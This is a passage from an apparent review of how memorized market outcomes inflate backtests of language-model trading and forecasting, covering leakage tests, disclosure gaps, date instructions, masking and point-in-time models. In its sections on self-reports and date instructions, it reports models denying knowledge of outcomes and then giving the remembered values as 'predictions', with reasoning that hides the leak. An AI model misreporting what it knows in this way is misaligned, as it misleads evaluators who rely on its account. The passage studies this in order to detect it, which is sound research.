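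The December version would also have had six more months of training, which might make it a better forecaster generally. To correct for this, the evaluator could test both versions on 2022, which is in neither's training data, and subtract the difference in their results for that year. The result would apply to small models, but larger ones may retain and use more of their training data.

Another option is to change what a model has learned and test it again on the same dates. Li and colleagues gave two small models extra training on news and prices for 30 large American companies from 2020 to 2022. They tested the models on the first half of 2022, which the new training data covered. Accuracy rose from 51.61% to 72.16% for Qwen2.5 7B and from 54.73% to 76.52% for Llama 3.1 8B.

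The market was the same before and after the extra training, so changed conditions cannot explain the gain. Practice at the task could have contributed, but accuracy on unseen data fell by about a fifth for both models, which suggests that most of the gain came from memorization.

The experiment shows that learning the outcomes can greatly improve a model's predictions, but it probably overstates the effect of ordinary training, where prices are a tiny part of the text. Llama 3.1's original training data ran to December 2023, yet the model was right only about 55% of the time before the extra training. If the task was to choose between up and down, its existing memory of 2022 gave it little advantage.

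Together, these studies make it likely that memory inflates some backtests substantially. None of them gives a figure that readers could subtract from another study's return, because the effect depends on the model, the companies, the years and the prompt.

### Other reasons for inflated returns

Reported returns can also be too high for reasons unrelated to the model's memory. *Can LLM-based Financial Investing Strategies Outperform the Market in Long Run?* (2025) argues that most tests of language-model trading use too few shares and too short a period. According to Gencay, the study re-tested published strategies on more than 100 securities over two decades, and their advantages shrank considerably. This happened even though the models could have seen data from most of that period in training, since most of it came before their cutoffs.

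Researchers can also inflate a result by trying many prompts or settings and reporting the best one, which is a separate problem from leakage. Ignoring trading costs inflates results too. Xu and colleagues cite a reproduction of TradingAgents on five shares over one year, in which the Sharpe ratio was 0.43 before costs and 0.22 after them. Researchers who compare a published backtest without costs to a later test with them could easily mistake the effect of costs for the effect of the model no longer remembering the outcomes.

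### What published studies disclose

Since the size of the effect varies so much, readers need enough detail about each study to judge whether leakage was possible. Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 studies from 2022 to 2026, comprising 13 trading systems, a benchmark, two market simulators and two proposed designs. They checked each study for six kinds of information, skipping any that did not apply, and found large gaps.

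| Topic | Studies it applied to | Full information | Partial | None |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Timing of data and trades | 14 | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| What the model might remember | 16 | 0 | 5 | 11 |
| Choice of companies or other assets | 14 | 0 | 11 | 3 |
| Trading costs | 14 | 0 | 7 | 7 |
| Choice of settings and repeated runs | 16 | 0 | 15 | 1 |
| Results in different market conditions | 14 | 6 | 6 | 2 |

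The last row comes from the review's table, but its text counts only four studies with full information on market conditions.

For full marks on memory, a study had to identify the exact version of every model and show that its training data ended before each test period. A suitable control, such as a point-in-time model, also qualified. None of the 16 studies met this standard, and 11 gave no relevant information. Those 11 include FinMem, FinAgent, FinCon and TradingAgents, four of the five agents whose returns fell by at least half in Li and colleagues' test.

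CryptoTrade explains the training cutoff for GPT-3.5 but not for GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which it also tests. Readers can therefore check whether GPT-3.5 might have known the outcomes, but they need to find the cutoffs for the other two models elsewhere.

The review measures reporting, not bias, and Xu and colleagues did not rerun any of the systems. A study that does not mention memory may have used only dates after the cutoff, and a fully documented study may still contain a programming error that lets in future prices. Xu and colleagues chose the 18 studies to cover different designs, not at random, and refined their criteria during the review, so the counts are not an estimate of how common these gaps are in the field.

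*Evaluating LLMs in Finance Requires Explicit Bias Consideration* (Kong, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examined a larger set of 164 papers on language models in finance, from major conferences between 2023 and 2025, and counted how many discussed each of five problems.

| Problem | Papers discussing it | Share of 164 |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring trading costs, computing costs or delays | 46 | 28.0% |
| Look-ahead bias | 44 | 26.8% |
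| Training that rewards confident answers over admitting uncertainty | 20 | 12.2% |
| Convincing explanations that the evidence does not support | 19 | 11.6% |
| Survivorship bias | 2 | 1.2% |

Many of these papers contain no backtest, so the 73% figure is not the share of backtests that ignore look-ahead bias. Kong and colleagues drew the 164 papers from a collection of 390 conference and workshop papers, only about a quarter of which were mainly about agents, forecasting or portfolios. Others dealt with tasks such as reading financial documents, where later knowledge may not matter. On the other hand, a paper counts as discussing look-ahead bias even if it did nothing to prevent it.

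Kong and colleagues also surveyed researchers and practitioners, 50 of whom answered all the required questions. More than half rated look-ahead bias "extremely critical" to the reliability of language models in finance. Yet only 22% said they always or often ran technical checks for the five problems, and 42% said they rarely or never did. Half named a lack of tools as the main obstacle, and 28% the difficulty of getting good point-in-time data. People who complete such a survey probably care about these problems more than most, so checks may be even rarer across the field.

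### What authors should record

Xu and colleagues recommend that authors decide before the final test what they want to claim, and keep the records needed to support the claim. The table summarises their list.

| Part of the test | What to record |
|---|---|
| The claim | A dated plan that names the assets, benchmark, main score and permitted adjustments, with any departures from it |
| Choice of assets | The selection rule and the date of the information it used, changes in the list, and the treatment of companies that left the market |
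| Information supplied | Availability times, tool responses, changes to the agent's notes, and the time of each signal and trade |
| Possible memory | Every model version and its training cutoff beside each test period, with the results and limits of any memory tests |
| Choice of settings | Every version tried, including failures, and the rule for choosing among them |
| Costs | Fees, price effects, delays and computing costs, with enough detail to get from the gross return to the net return |
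| Uncertainty | The result of every complete run, the method of combining them, and the rule for when to stop testing |

Researchers need to update their record of what a model may remember whenever its developer releases a new version. A backtest on early 2024 might cover a period after one version's training cutoff but before the next one's, even if the product's name stays the same.

Authors have to keep some of these records while they work because they cannot reconstruct them later. If a researcher tries four prompts with three memory settings and saves only the best of the 12 combinations, nobody can work out afterwards how much of its return came from picking the best one.

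Kong and colleagues want a stricter, pass-or-fail standard. A backtest that fails any of their requirements could serve as a proof of concept but not support a claim about real-world profits. For look-ahead bias, researchers would have to disclose the latest date covered by the model's training, including any later fine-tuning, and test only on later dates.

Kong and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the expense of good historical data puts small research groups at a disadvantage, but reply that researchers without the data should make a narrower claim. That is reasonable when prices or company lists are missing, but more funding would not reveal what is in an undisclosed training set.

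## Do date instructions, self-reports or hidden names stop a model from using what it remembers?

If researchers test a model only on dates after its training data ends, they can't use most of market history. To use older dates, they often rely on the prompt instead. They tell the model to answer as of a past date, ask it which outcomes it remembers, or hide names and dates that could help it identify the case. None of this changes the model's weights, so whatever it remembers may still affect its answers.

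### Asking the model what it knows

Qian and colleagues tested date instructions and self-reports with a set of questions called FinDendro. It covers 2,226 dated American facts from January 1999 to September 2026. Of these, 1,353 are monthly economic figures as first published, 540 are month-end share prices of 50 large companies as quoted at the time, and 333 record whether the Federal Reserve raised, lowered or left its interest rate unchanged in a given month. Each fact appears in four separate prompts.

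| Prompt | Example | Options |
|---|---|---|
| Value | What was inflation in June 2023? | Four values, from 2.8% to 3.4% |
| Recall | Recall inflation in June 2023 from memory | Each value twice, once as known and once as a guess |
| Predict | Predict inflation in June 2023 | Each value twice, once as already known and once as a prediction |
| Dated prediction | The same, assuming that today is 31 May 2023 | The same as for "predict" |

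In each of the last three prompts, the model chooses one option that gives both its answer and its claim about whether it knew that answer.

A model can often pick the right value without remembering it, because many economic figures barely change from month to month. Repeating the previous month's value gives the right option for 47% of the numerical facts, so Qian and colleagues exclude those facts when they measure knowledge. The Federal Reserve kept its rate unchanged in 78% of months, so the researchers calculate a model's accuracy separately for rises, cuts and unchanged months, then average the three. A model that always answers "unchanged" therefore scores only a third. The controlled set contains 1,340 facts, on which guessing scores about 27%.

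| Model | Correct on the value question | Claimed to know | Correct when it claimed to know | Correct when it denied knowing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 95% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 65% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 83% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43% | 48% | 58% | 29% |

The claims cover all 2,226 facts, but the accuracy figures cover only the controlled ones. Other figures in the study imply that GPT-5 claimed to know about 45% of the controlled facts, still far fewer than it answered correctly.

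All four models were more accurate on facts they claimed to know, so their self-reports are somewhat informative. An evaluator might therefore drop those facts and test the model on the rest. For the period covered by GPT-5's training data, this would keep 46% of the controlled facts, but GPT-5 still answers 75% of them correctly, compared with 33% of later facts. The filter works better for GPT-4o, which answers 37% of the remaining facts correctly and 32% of later ones. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures are 31% and 27%, but the filter keeps only 22% of the facts.

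Self-reports were least reliable for share prices, which matter most in a trading test. GPT-5 chose the right price 59% of the time but reported only 5% of the prices as known.

### Giving the model a past date

The next table compares the "predict" prompt with the dated prediction, which differs only in the instruction about the date.

| Model | Claimed to know, no date given | Claimed to know, past date given | Correct, no date given | Correct, past date given |
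|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1% | 76% | 75% |
| GPT-4o | 33% | 4% | 43% | 44% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 63% | 0% | 41% | 41% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 37% | 46% | 44% | 43% |

The instruction almost eliminated claims of knowledge by three of the models. This follows the instruction, since nobody on 31 May 2023 could have known June's inflation. But the models chose the right values about as often as before and called them predictions. For example, when told that it was 31 December 2020, GPT-5 denied knowing Intel's share price at the end of January 2021, then gave the correct price, $55.51, as a prediction.

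One such answer could be a lucky guess among four options, but over the whole test GPT-5's dated predictions were right 83% of the time for the period its training data covers and 39% of the time for the period afterwards. The 39% is a better baseline than the 27% expected from guessing, because GPT-5 achieved it without any memory of the outcomes.

These prompts supplied no data and required an answer, so the results may not apply to every backtest. However, Lopez-Lira and colleagues also found that instructions to respect a past date did not prevent accurate recall. In FinDendro, asking for a prediction instead of the value lowered accuracy from 50% to 43% for GPT-4o and from 54% to 44% for DeepSeek-V3.2, but GPT-5 stayed at 76%.

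### Measuring where a model's knowledge ends

Qian and colleagues also use the value question to find a model's measured knowledge boundary. They take the model's accuracy on controlled facts from 2015 to 2020 and set a threshold halfway between that and chance:

threshold = chance + ½ × (accuracy in 2015–2020 − chance)

For a model that scored 60% in those years, the threshold is 27 + ½ × (60 − 27) = 43.5%. The boundary is the last quarter in which the model's two-quarter average accuracy stays above the threshold. A similar rule finds the quarter in which the model stops claiming to know most of what it used to claim.

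| Model | Knowledge ends | Claims end | Cutoff the model gives when asked | Stated cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Q3 2024 | Q3 2024 | October 2024 | September 2024 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Q3 2024 | Q4 2024 | July 2024 | None published |
| GPT-4o | Q1 2023 | Q2 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Q2 2021 | Q1 2023 | December 2023 | December 2023 |

Llama 3.3 70B's knowledge ends ten quarters before its stated cutoff. Qian and colleagues point out that their test measures what the model retained, whereas a stated cutoff describes the training data. People keep writing about an event for years, so text collected up to the end of 2023 probably repeats the figures for 2019 much more often than those for 2023. A model that needs many repetitions to learn a number would then lose accuracy on figures from well before the end of its training data.

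Noise may also account for some of the ten quarters. Llama 3.3 70B was less accurate to begin with, so its threshold is closer to chance. For recent years, each two-quarter average uses only about 60 controlled facts, so its standard error is around six percentage points.

Llama 3.3 70B may know something about the period after June 2021. In the recall test by Gao and colleagues, it gave some definite answers about share prices in 2022. A model that cannot give the unemployment rate for March 2022 may still have learned that shares fell that year. Qian and colleagues recommend testing only on periods after the measured boundary, with a margin for error. It would be safer to use only periods after the stated cutoff as well, if that is later.

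The boundary for DeepSeek-V3.2 also affects Benhenda's comparison of trading results, which treated July to December 2024 as new to the models. DeepSeek's training data seems to include information about the first three months of that period.

### Instructed ignorance and real ignorance

*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) directly tested an instruction to forget by comparing its effect with real ignorance. The study gave nine models 477 yes-or-no questions from Metaculus and told them to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. The outcomes of 201 questions came before the earliest of the nine training cutoffs, so every model could have learned them. The outcomes of the other 276 came after the latest cutoff. If the instruction worked and the two sets were equally hard, the models should have done equally well on both.

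Without the instruction, the models had much better Brier scores on the earlier questions. The instruction closed 48% of this gap. The remaining gap was 0.086 for three models trained to reason at length before answering and 0.064 for the other six. For comparison, always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25.

Asking the models to write out their reasoning did not solve the problem. With the instruction in place, 98.8% of the reasoning from the three reasoning models did not refer to anything after 2022, but their gap was 0.097. Reading a model's reasoning therefore cannot rule out a leak, although it does expose some. For example, when asked whether a new country would join NATO in 2023, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 100% and explained that Turkey and Hungary had already ratified, which they did only in 2023.

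The two sets of questions seem to have been about equally hard for people. Early forecasts by Metaculus users had Brier scores of 0.232 on the earlier set and 0.243 on the later one. But those users could read the news when they made each forecast. For a model with no information from after 2022, a question about 2023 should be easier than one about 2025, because less can change by then. So some of the 52% may not be leakage.

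Another comparison avoids this problem by giving two models the same questions. On questions settled in the last quarter of 2024, DeepSeek-V3.2 had a Brier score of 0.136, while GPT-5.1, whose training data end in September 2024, scored 0.204. On questions whose outcomes neither model could have known, DeepSeek was slightly worse, at 0.23 against 0.21. DeepSeek did better only on questions whose outcomes could have been in its training data.

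This result also shows that a boundary based on monthly financial figures, like FinDendro's, may not hold for other kinds of event. FinDendro's boundary for DeepSeek-V3.2 is September 2024, but the model's knowledge seems to include news from the following three months.

The instruction closed 91% of the gap on business questions but only 33% on politics and geopolitics. Li and colleagues suggest that a model's memory of heavily reported events is harder to suppress. If so, a date instruction would be least effective in tests that cover elections, wars or market crashes.

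### Changing only the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) check whether a model follows a date instruction. Their test doesn't compare the model's forecasts with any outcome. One version of their prompt gives today's date as 15 May 2005, with American interest rates at 3.0%, economic growth at 3.6% and inflation at 3.5%. The other gives the same figures but changes today's date to 15 February 2030. In both, they tell the model to use no knowledge from after 15 May 2002, apart from those figures, and ask it to forecast the interest rate a year ahead.

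A model that followed the instruction would use only the three figures, which are the same in the 2005 and 2030 versions. Its forecasts should therefore have the same distribution in both, and a difference suggests that the date led the model to use knowledge it was told to ignore.

Eliseev and Seleznev ran this test on Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1 for 80 quarterly dates from 2005 to 2025. For each version, they collected 100 forecasts of interest rates, inflation and growth. All three models failed for all three statistics, and the differences between versions were especially large around the 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic. In November 2008, growth was 0.8% and inflation was 3.7%. The models usually treated these figures as signs that a recession was starting when given the true date, but treated inflation as a greater concern when given the 2030 date.

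The models ignored the instruction, but this does not prove look-ahead leakage. The instruction for November 2008 also ruled out the three preceding years of news, so, as in Jia's test, the date may have prompted the models to recall only what people knew at the time.

In a second test, Eliseev and Seleznev allowed knowledge up to the forecast date, as an ordinary backtest does. All three models failed again. In this test, a difference can come from legitimate knowledge of the period as well as from later information, but in at least one case the leak was clear. Qwen3 was told that it was 15 August 2008, yet it based its inflation forecast partly on a sharp fall in oil prices "in late 2008 and early 2009".

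The test assumes that a model treats all distant future dates alike. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this with dates up to 2035 and found mostly small differences, although Qwen3's growth forecasts changed with the season. A model with leakage could also pass the test if it used knowledge it should not have in the same way in both versions.

### Hiding the company's name

Masking hides names to try to prevent the model from recognising the case and using what it remembers about it. In an early test, Glasserman and Lin asked GPT-3.5 whether headlines were good or bad news for a company. A simulated portfolio then bought shares in companies with good news and bet against those with bad news, holding each position for about a day. They repeated the test after replacing the company's name and up to 20 of its products with "Blahblahblah".

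The table gives average daily returns in basis points, without trading costs. GPT-3.5's training data ended in September 2021.

| Headlines | Period | Names shown | Names hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the web, 6,723 companies | January 2015 to September 2021 | 25.08 | 30.97 |
| From the web, 6,723 companies | October 2021 to December 2022 | 16.32 | 11.09 |
| Reuters, 678 large companies | January 2015 to September 2021 | 10.74 | 13.84 |
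| Reuters, 678 large companies | October 2021 to December 2022 | 6.07 | 12.23 |

Both sets of headlines gave higher returns before October 2021 when the company names were hidden from GPT-3.5, although only the Reuters difference was clearly significant. If the model had used its memory of returns, hiding the names should have lowered its results. Glasserman and Lin attribute the increase to a distraction effect, in which the model's general knowledge of a company interferes with its reading of the headline.

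One example is the headline "Pfizer to buy Allergan in 160 billion deal". GPT-3.5 classified it as bad news for Allergan when the name was shown and good news when it was hidden. Allergan's shares rose 6%, so a trade based on the answer with the name hidden would have made money. Six months later the deal collapsed and the shares fell 15%. GPT-3.5's training data may have included this, in which case information about the future led to a worse one-day trade.

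The result does not show that leakage was small, because a loss from distraction could have outweighed a large gain from remembered returns. The masking was also incomplete. In a headline about a delay to the video game *Halo Infinite*, the program hid "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the game's title, which is enough to identify the company.

Lopez-Lira and colleagues found the same problem with longer texts when GPT-4o recognised the furniture maker Ethan Allen from a masked call. Engelberg and co-authors developed a more thorough method called entity neutering. A language model removes identifying terms and paraphrases the text, then a separate model tries to name the company. The process repeats until the second model can't identify it.

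After more than 500,000 financial news articles were neutered to hide the company's identity, ChatGPT and other models named the right company no more often than chance would predict. Among the articles whose company the models could not identify, the original and neutered versions had the same sentiment more than 90% of the time, and sentiment from either version predicted returns about equally well.

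This suggests that names add little when a model only has to judge the tone of an article. But the comparison leaves out articles that the method failed to disguise, and these may be the ones about famous companies and events, which models remember best. A model that cannot name the company may also still remember something relevant. A neutered article about an airline cancelling most of its flights could show that it dates from early 2020, and a model may remember what happened to airline shares that spring.

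### Trading with hidden names and dates

Trading agents need more extensive masking because a real name or date can also reach them through a tool. In *From Knowing to Doing*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built KTD-FIN, a test in which software translates every name and date on its way to and from the agent. The agents trade shares in the CSI 300, an index of 300 large Chinese companies. They receive prices, trading volumes and figures calculated from these, but no news or company accounts. The test has four masking conditions.

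| Condition | Company | Date | Reasons one model gave for its trades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright | Real | Real | Well-known companies and industries, such as Kweichow Moutai as a leading liquor maker |
| Stock-blind | Alias | Real | Recent returns, with vague remarks about valuation |
| Date-blind | Real | Day number | Industries and valuation |
| Blinded | Alias | Day number | Recent returns, volatility and losses |

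Hiding the company changed the model's reasons much more than hiding the date did. But hiding the company also hides facts an investor would have known on the decision date, such as that Kweichow Moutai makes liquor, so the larger change isn't evidence that masking removed look-ahead leakage.

The returns are more informative. Zhu and colleagues ran four models on ten test periods of about two months each, with names and dates either shown or hidden. The table gives median returns.

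| Model | Names and dates shown | Names and dates hidden | Change, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-3.5-Flash | −2.11% | −1.83% | +0.28 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.15% | −1.43% | −1.28 |
| Doubao-Seed-2.0 | −2.97% | −4.07% | −1.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.40% | −1.44% | −1.04 |

Three of the four models did worse with names and dates hidden, which could mean that memory had been helping them. But trading costs may account for most of Claude Opus 4.7's 1.04-point fall. Its yearly trading rose from 21 to 74 times the value of its portfolio. At the test's average charge of about 0.1% per trade, the extra trading would cost roughly 0.9 points over two months.

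Zhu and colleagues also gave Step-3.5-Flash only the list of companies and its account details, with no market data. The model made some trades and lost 0.16% when it saw real names and dates, but held cash when it saw aliases. The names alone were therefore enough to make it trade, but the loss is not evidence that it remembered which shares would rise.

To check the masking, Zhu and colleagues asked ten models to identify the share and date from masked data for 200 share-date combinations. The best models named the right company 3.0% of the time, compared with 0.3% for random guessing. Even when allowed five guesses at the company and a margin of seven trading days on the date, no model got both right in more than 1.5% of cases.

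The masking hid dates less well than companies. One model, GLM-5.1, came within seven trading days of the right date in 16.0% of cases, compared with 1.9% for guessing. The agent also sees how far the index has moved since the test began. The CSI 300 rose 24.3% between 9 September and 15 November 2024, and a model that recognised this jump might recall how the market moved next without identifying the companies in its portfolio.

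### Splitting the return into its sources

A profit made under masking may still not come from skill at choosing shares. In its main test, KTD-FIN ran ten models from January 2024 to April 2026 with all names and dates hidden, and split each model's return into three parts:

return = market + style + stock selection

The market part is the return that the shares in the index had in common. The style part comes from favouring certain kinds of share, such as those that have risen recently or that fluctuate a lot. To estimate it, Zhu and colleagues measured nine such characteristics for every share and calculated how strongly each day's returns were linked to them. The rest counts as stock selection, which is close to Wang's strict definition of alpha.

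| Model | Market | Style | Stock selection | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +41.8% | +29.2% | −0.7% | +70.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +35.0% | +16.6% | +0.2% | +51.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | +40.0% | +11.8% | −14.9% | +36.9% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | +32.1% | +22.0% | −77.8% | −23.7% |

Only Claude Opus 4.7, of the ten, had a positive figure for stock selection, and that figure was close to zero. Qwen3.6-Plus earned far more than the index, which returned 36.9%, but none of its advantage came from choosing individual shares well.

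The four models with the worst selection figures also traded the most, at 73 to 101 times their portfolio's value a year. Trading that much would cost roughly 7% to 10% of the portfolio's value a year, and some of this cost may appear as poor selection. None of the ten models had a matching run with real names over this period, so the split does not show whether memory would have improved their selection.

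### Blindfolded agents

*Can Blindfolded LLMs Still Trade?* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) applies masking to S&P 500 stocks. Its system, BlindTrade, replaces each company's name with a code such as STOCK_0026 and hides the names of products and executives in the news. Four agents running on Gemini 2.5 Flash score the stocks on recent price trends, news, likely reversals and risk. A separate trained program uses the scores to choose a portfolio.

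From 2 January to 1 August 2025, BlindTrade had an average Sharpe ratio of 1.40 over 20 runs, compared with 0.64 for a fund that tracks the index. In a longer test with slightly different settings, its ratio was higher than the fund's in 2025 (1.02 against 0.54) but much lower in 2024 (0.34 against 1.70).

To check for leakage, Jeon and Lee randomly swapped the system's scores among the shares. The correlation between scores and later returns fell from 0.015 to 0.0004, which they take as a sign that the original scores contained a legitimate signal. But swapping would remove the correlation whether the scores came from remembered outcomes or real forecasts, so this check cannot distinguish between the two.

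The test dates are better evidence about the role of memory. Li and colleagues list January 2025 as the training cutoff for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so the model could have remembered outcomes from 2024 but almost none from the 2025 test. BlindTrade did much worse in 2024 than in 2025, which is the opposite of what we would expect if memory had driven its results. The masking may have worked, or the strategy may have been unsuited to the rising market of 2024. Jeon and Lee acknowledge that they never ran the system with real names, so the effect of their masking is unknown.

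### Lost memory or lost information

Masking the Apple snapshot of 29 July 2020 would require hiding more than the company's name, because quarterly revenue of $58.3 billion and a market value of $1.6 trillion would identify Apple almost as clearly. Without those figures, however, the model couldn't judge whether the shares were expensive. Hiding the date would also mean removing references to the pandemic and near-zero interest rates, which any investor that day would have taken into account.

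If a model scores lower after masking, the masking may have stopped it from recalling the outcome, or it may have removed information needed for a sound decision. If the score stays the same, the model may have recognised the case anyway, or the benefit of removing a distraction may have offset the loss of memory.

One way to separate these effects is to run the masked and unmasked tests both before and after the training cutoff. After the cutoff the model has no outcomes to remember, so any difference between masked and unmasked results comes from the other effects of masking or from chance. If those other effects are the same in both periods, subtracting the later difference from the earlier one leaves memory's contribution. Glasserman and Lin's results allow this calculation, again in basis points per day.

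| Headlines | Gain from showing names, before the cutoff | Gain from showing names, after the cutoff | Implied contribution of memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuters | −3.10 | −6.16 | +3.06 |
| Web | −5.89 | +5.23 | −11.12 |

Memory appears to have raised returns with the Reuters headlines and lowered them by a much larger amount with the web headlines. The period after the cutoff had only 314 trading days, and neither difference measured in that period was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so the data cannot establish whether memory raises or lowers returns. The method needs a long period after the cutoff, which a newly released model does not yet have.

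## Can a model be built or altered so that it does not know the future?

Date instructions and masking do not remove what a model has memorized. A more thorough remedy is to train a new model only on text from before the decision date. Adjusting an existing model's output to suppress what it has memorized takes less computation than retraining.

### Training on dated text

To build a point-in-time model, developers collect dated text, discard everything dated after the cutoff and train on the rest. A backtest that covers many years needs many such models, because a model trained only on text up to 1999 would misread much of the news from 2015. Developers therefore save a version for each year, and the evaluator uses the 2014 version for decisions made in 2015.

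Two small model families from 2024 established the approach. The first version of Sarkar's StoriesLM was trained on news from 1900, and each later version added one more year, up to 1963. Drinkall and colleagues released the other, Time Machine GPT.

*Chronologically Consistent Large Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025) presents ChronoBERT, which turns text into embeddings, and ChronoGPT, which writes text. The researchers had only 7 billion tokens of suitable text from before 2000, so they trained the first ChronoBERT on the same text dozens of times. They made each later version by training the previous year's model on the next year's text.

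*DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead trained twelve models from scratch. This takes more computation, but every model gets the same amount of training, so a difference between two models is more likely to come from the period their text covers. The largest family, PIT, comes from *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*. The developers trained its 4-billion-parameter model on web text in date order and released a version for the end of each year.

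| Family | Parameters | Training text | Cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChronoBERT | 0.15 billion | 460 to 525 billion tokens | 1999–2024 |
| ChronoGPT, later release | About 1.5 billion | About 70 billion tokens | 1999–2024 |
| DatedGPT | 1.3 billion | About 100 billion tokens per version | 2013–2024 |
| PIT-4B | 4.2 billion | 1 trillion tokens in total | 2013–2024 |

The date attached to each text matters as much here as it does in a snapshot. Yan and colleagues used the date on which Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, saved each page. A page saved in 2015 may have been written in the 1990s, but it cannot describe anything that happened in 2016. Publication dates are riskier. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (He, Lv and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up paper from the ChronoGPT team, warns that scanned print can carry the wrong date and let later text into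 an early version of the model.

### Instruction data without later knowledge

After this first stage, a model can only continue a text. To make it answer questions, developers train it further on example requests and answers. Most public collections of such examples come from recent models or from people writing recently, so they can add later knowledge to a model whose original training text contained none.

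For ChronoGPT-Instruct, He and colleagues had GPT-4.1 judge whether each example could have been written using only knowledge from before 2000. They kept about 425,000 examples on which it was fully confident, and used the same set for every version.

Yan and colleagues made a separate set of question-and-answer pairs for each year from that year's web pages. A current model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote the pairs for each page using only words from that page and a fixed list of connecting words. A program rejected any pair that broke this rule. The rule controls the wording but not the choice of questions, so a model from 2026 might still select details that later turned out to matter.

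The filter for the PIT models has a clearer gap. It removes facts that could become outdated, so it can keep a lasting fact that nobody knew at the cutoff. Its instructions give a statement about React 18, a programming tool released in 2022, as an example to keep, so a version with a 2013 cutoff could learn about it. This would hardly affect a test on share prices, but the same gap could let through a more useful fact.

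Developers check the finished models by asking about famous events. In a test by He and colleagues, each version of ChronoGPT-Instruct had to complete sentences such as one about the virus that caused a health crisis in 2003. The versions correctly completed 76 of 80 sentences about events before their cutoffs and none of 76 about later events. Such a test would expose a large error in the dates of the training text, but probably not a few misdated articles about a small company.

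A model can correctly answer a question about the future without a leak. The 2020 version of ChronoBERT named Donald Trump as the winner of the 2024 election, which He et al. attribute to the model's tendency to name a recent or famous president.

### What the models lose

*Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models* concludes that developers must give up "very little" performance to remove look-ahead bias, but its results are more mixed. The table compares the 2024 version of PIT-4B with two ordinary models.

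| Test | PIT-4B | Gemma-3-4B | LLaMA-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag: choose the most plausible continuation | 72.2% | 76.0% | 76.0% |
| ARC-easy: science questions | 54.4% | 81.8% | 72.1% |
| Average of seven tests | 58.1% | 69.2% | 66.1% |

The gap is small for everyday common sense and large for science questions. On MMLU, a four-option test of academic knowledge, Yan and colleagues found that the 2024 versions of DatedGPT and PIT-4B scored 23.7% and 23.1%, no better than guessing. An ordinary model with 1.7 billion parameters scored only 27.1%, so small size probably explains much of the poor performance.

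The models also have little financial knowledge. Qian and colleagues tested Time Machine GPT, ChronoGPT-Instruct and DatedGPT on their FinDendro questions, and all three families scored near chance both before and after their cutoffs. Such a model has few outcomes to leak, but that also makes it a poor substitute for a large model that has memorized thousands of exact prices.

PIT-4B and DatedGPT also could not easily run a trading agent. They were built for texts of up to 2,048 tokens, or roughly 1,500 words, which is too short for a snapshot with several news articles and a record of recent trades.

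More money would not fully solve the problem. Merchant and Levy (2025) point out in *A Fast and Effective Solution to the Problem of Look-ahead Bias* that developers collected much of the text behind today's best models only recently. There may not be enough older text to train a model of that quality with an early cutoff.

### Measuring leakage with two versions

A point-in-time model family lets researchers run the same test with and without the outcomes in the training data. Yan and colleagues did this with 61,290 company headlines from 2014 to 2024, which the models labelled as good, bad or neutral for the share price. In the clean run, each headline was labelled by the version from the year before it was published. In the other, the 2024 version labelled all of them.

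The table shows how many basis points higher the next-day return was when the label was one standard deviation more favourable. It also gives the Sharpe ratio of a portfolio that bought shares with good news and shorted those with bad news.

| Model | Extra return, clean | Extra return, 2024 version | Sharpe ratio, clean | Sharpe ratio, 2024 version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DatedGPT, instruction-tuned | 28.3 | 33.0 | 3.20 | 3.65 |
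| PIT-4B, base | 29.6 | 32.7 | 3.37 | 3.52 |
| PIT-4B, instruction-tuned | 5.9 | 9.7 | 0.86 | 1.46 |

For DatedGPT, the extra return rose by 4.7 basis points, or 17%. But Yan and colleagues report a much larger "lookahead premium" of 26.4 basis points, which comes from a different calculation:

return = *β*₁ × clean label + *β*₂ × (2024 label − clean label) + error

The premium is *β*₂ multiplied by the standard deviation of the difference between the labels. It was 26.4 basis points for DatedGPT (*t*-statistic 10.65) and 40.1 for the base PIT-4B. ChronoGPT showed no significant premium, but its clean labels barely predicted returns.

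Yan and colleagues interpret a positive *β*₂ as information that only a model with later training data could have. It can also arise without any memory, which is easier to see if we rearrange the formula:

return = (*β*₁ − *β*₂) × clean label + *β*₂ × 2024 label + error

*β*₂ is the weight on the 2024 version's label when both labels are used together. If two analysts read the same headlines and make independent mistakes, each one's labels add information to the other's, so both get a positive weight. If their mistakes vary as much as the true tone of the headlines, the formula gives a "premium" two-thirds as large as the effect of one analyst's labels, even though neither analyst knows the future.

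A useful control would replace the 2024 version with the 2013 version, which cannot have memorized any of the outcomes. If the premium stayed about the same, memorization would not be the cause. Without that control, the rise from 28.3 to 33.0 is a better guide to the size of the leakage. That rise may also include some general improvement, since DatedGPT's average benchmark score rose from 39.4 for the 2013 version to 41.8 for the 2024 one.

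### Why other studies find little difference

In a test using news headlines from 2008 to 2023, He and colleagues concluded that look-ahead bias was modest. They turned the headlines into embeddings and used a regression to predict the next day's returns. A portfolio based on ChronoBERT, always using a version from before the test year, had a Sharpe ratio of 4.80. Llama 3.1 8B is more than 50 times larger and its training data cover the whole period, but its ratio was 4.90, which was not a statistically significant difference.

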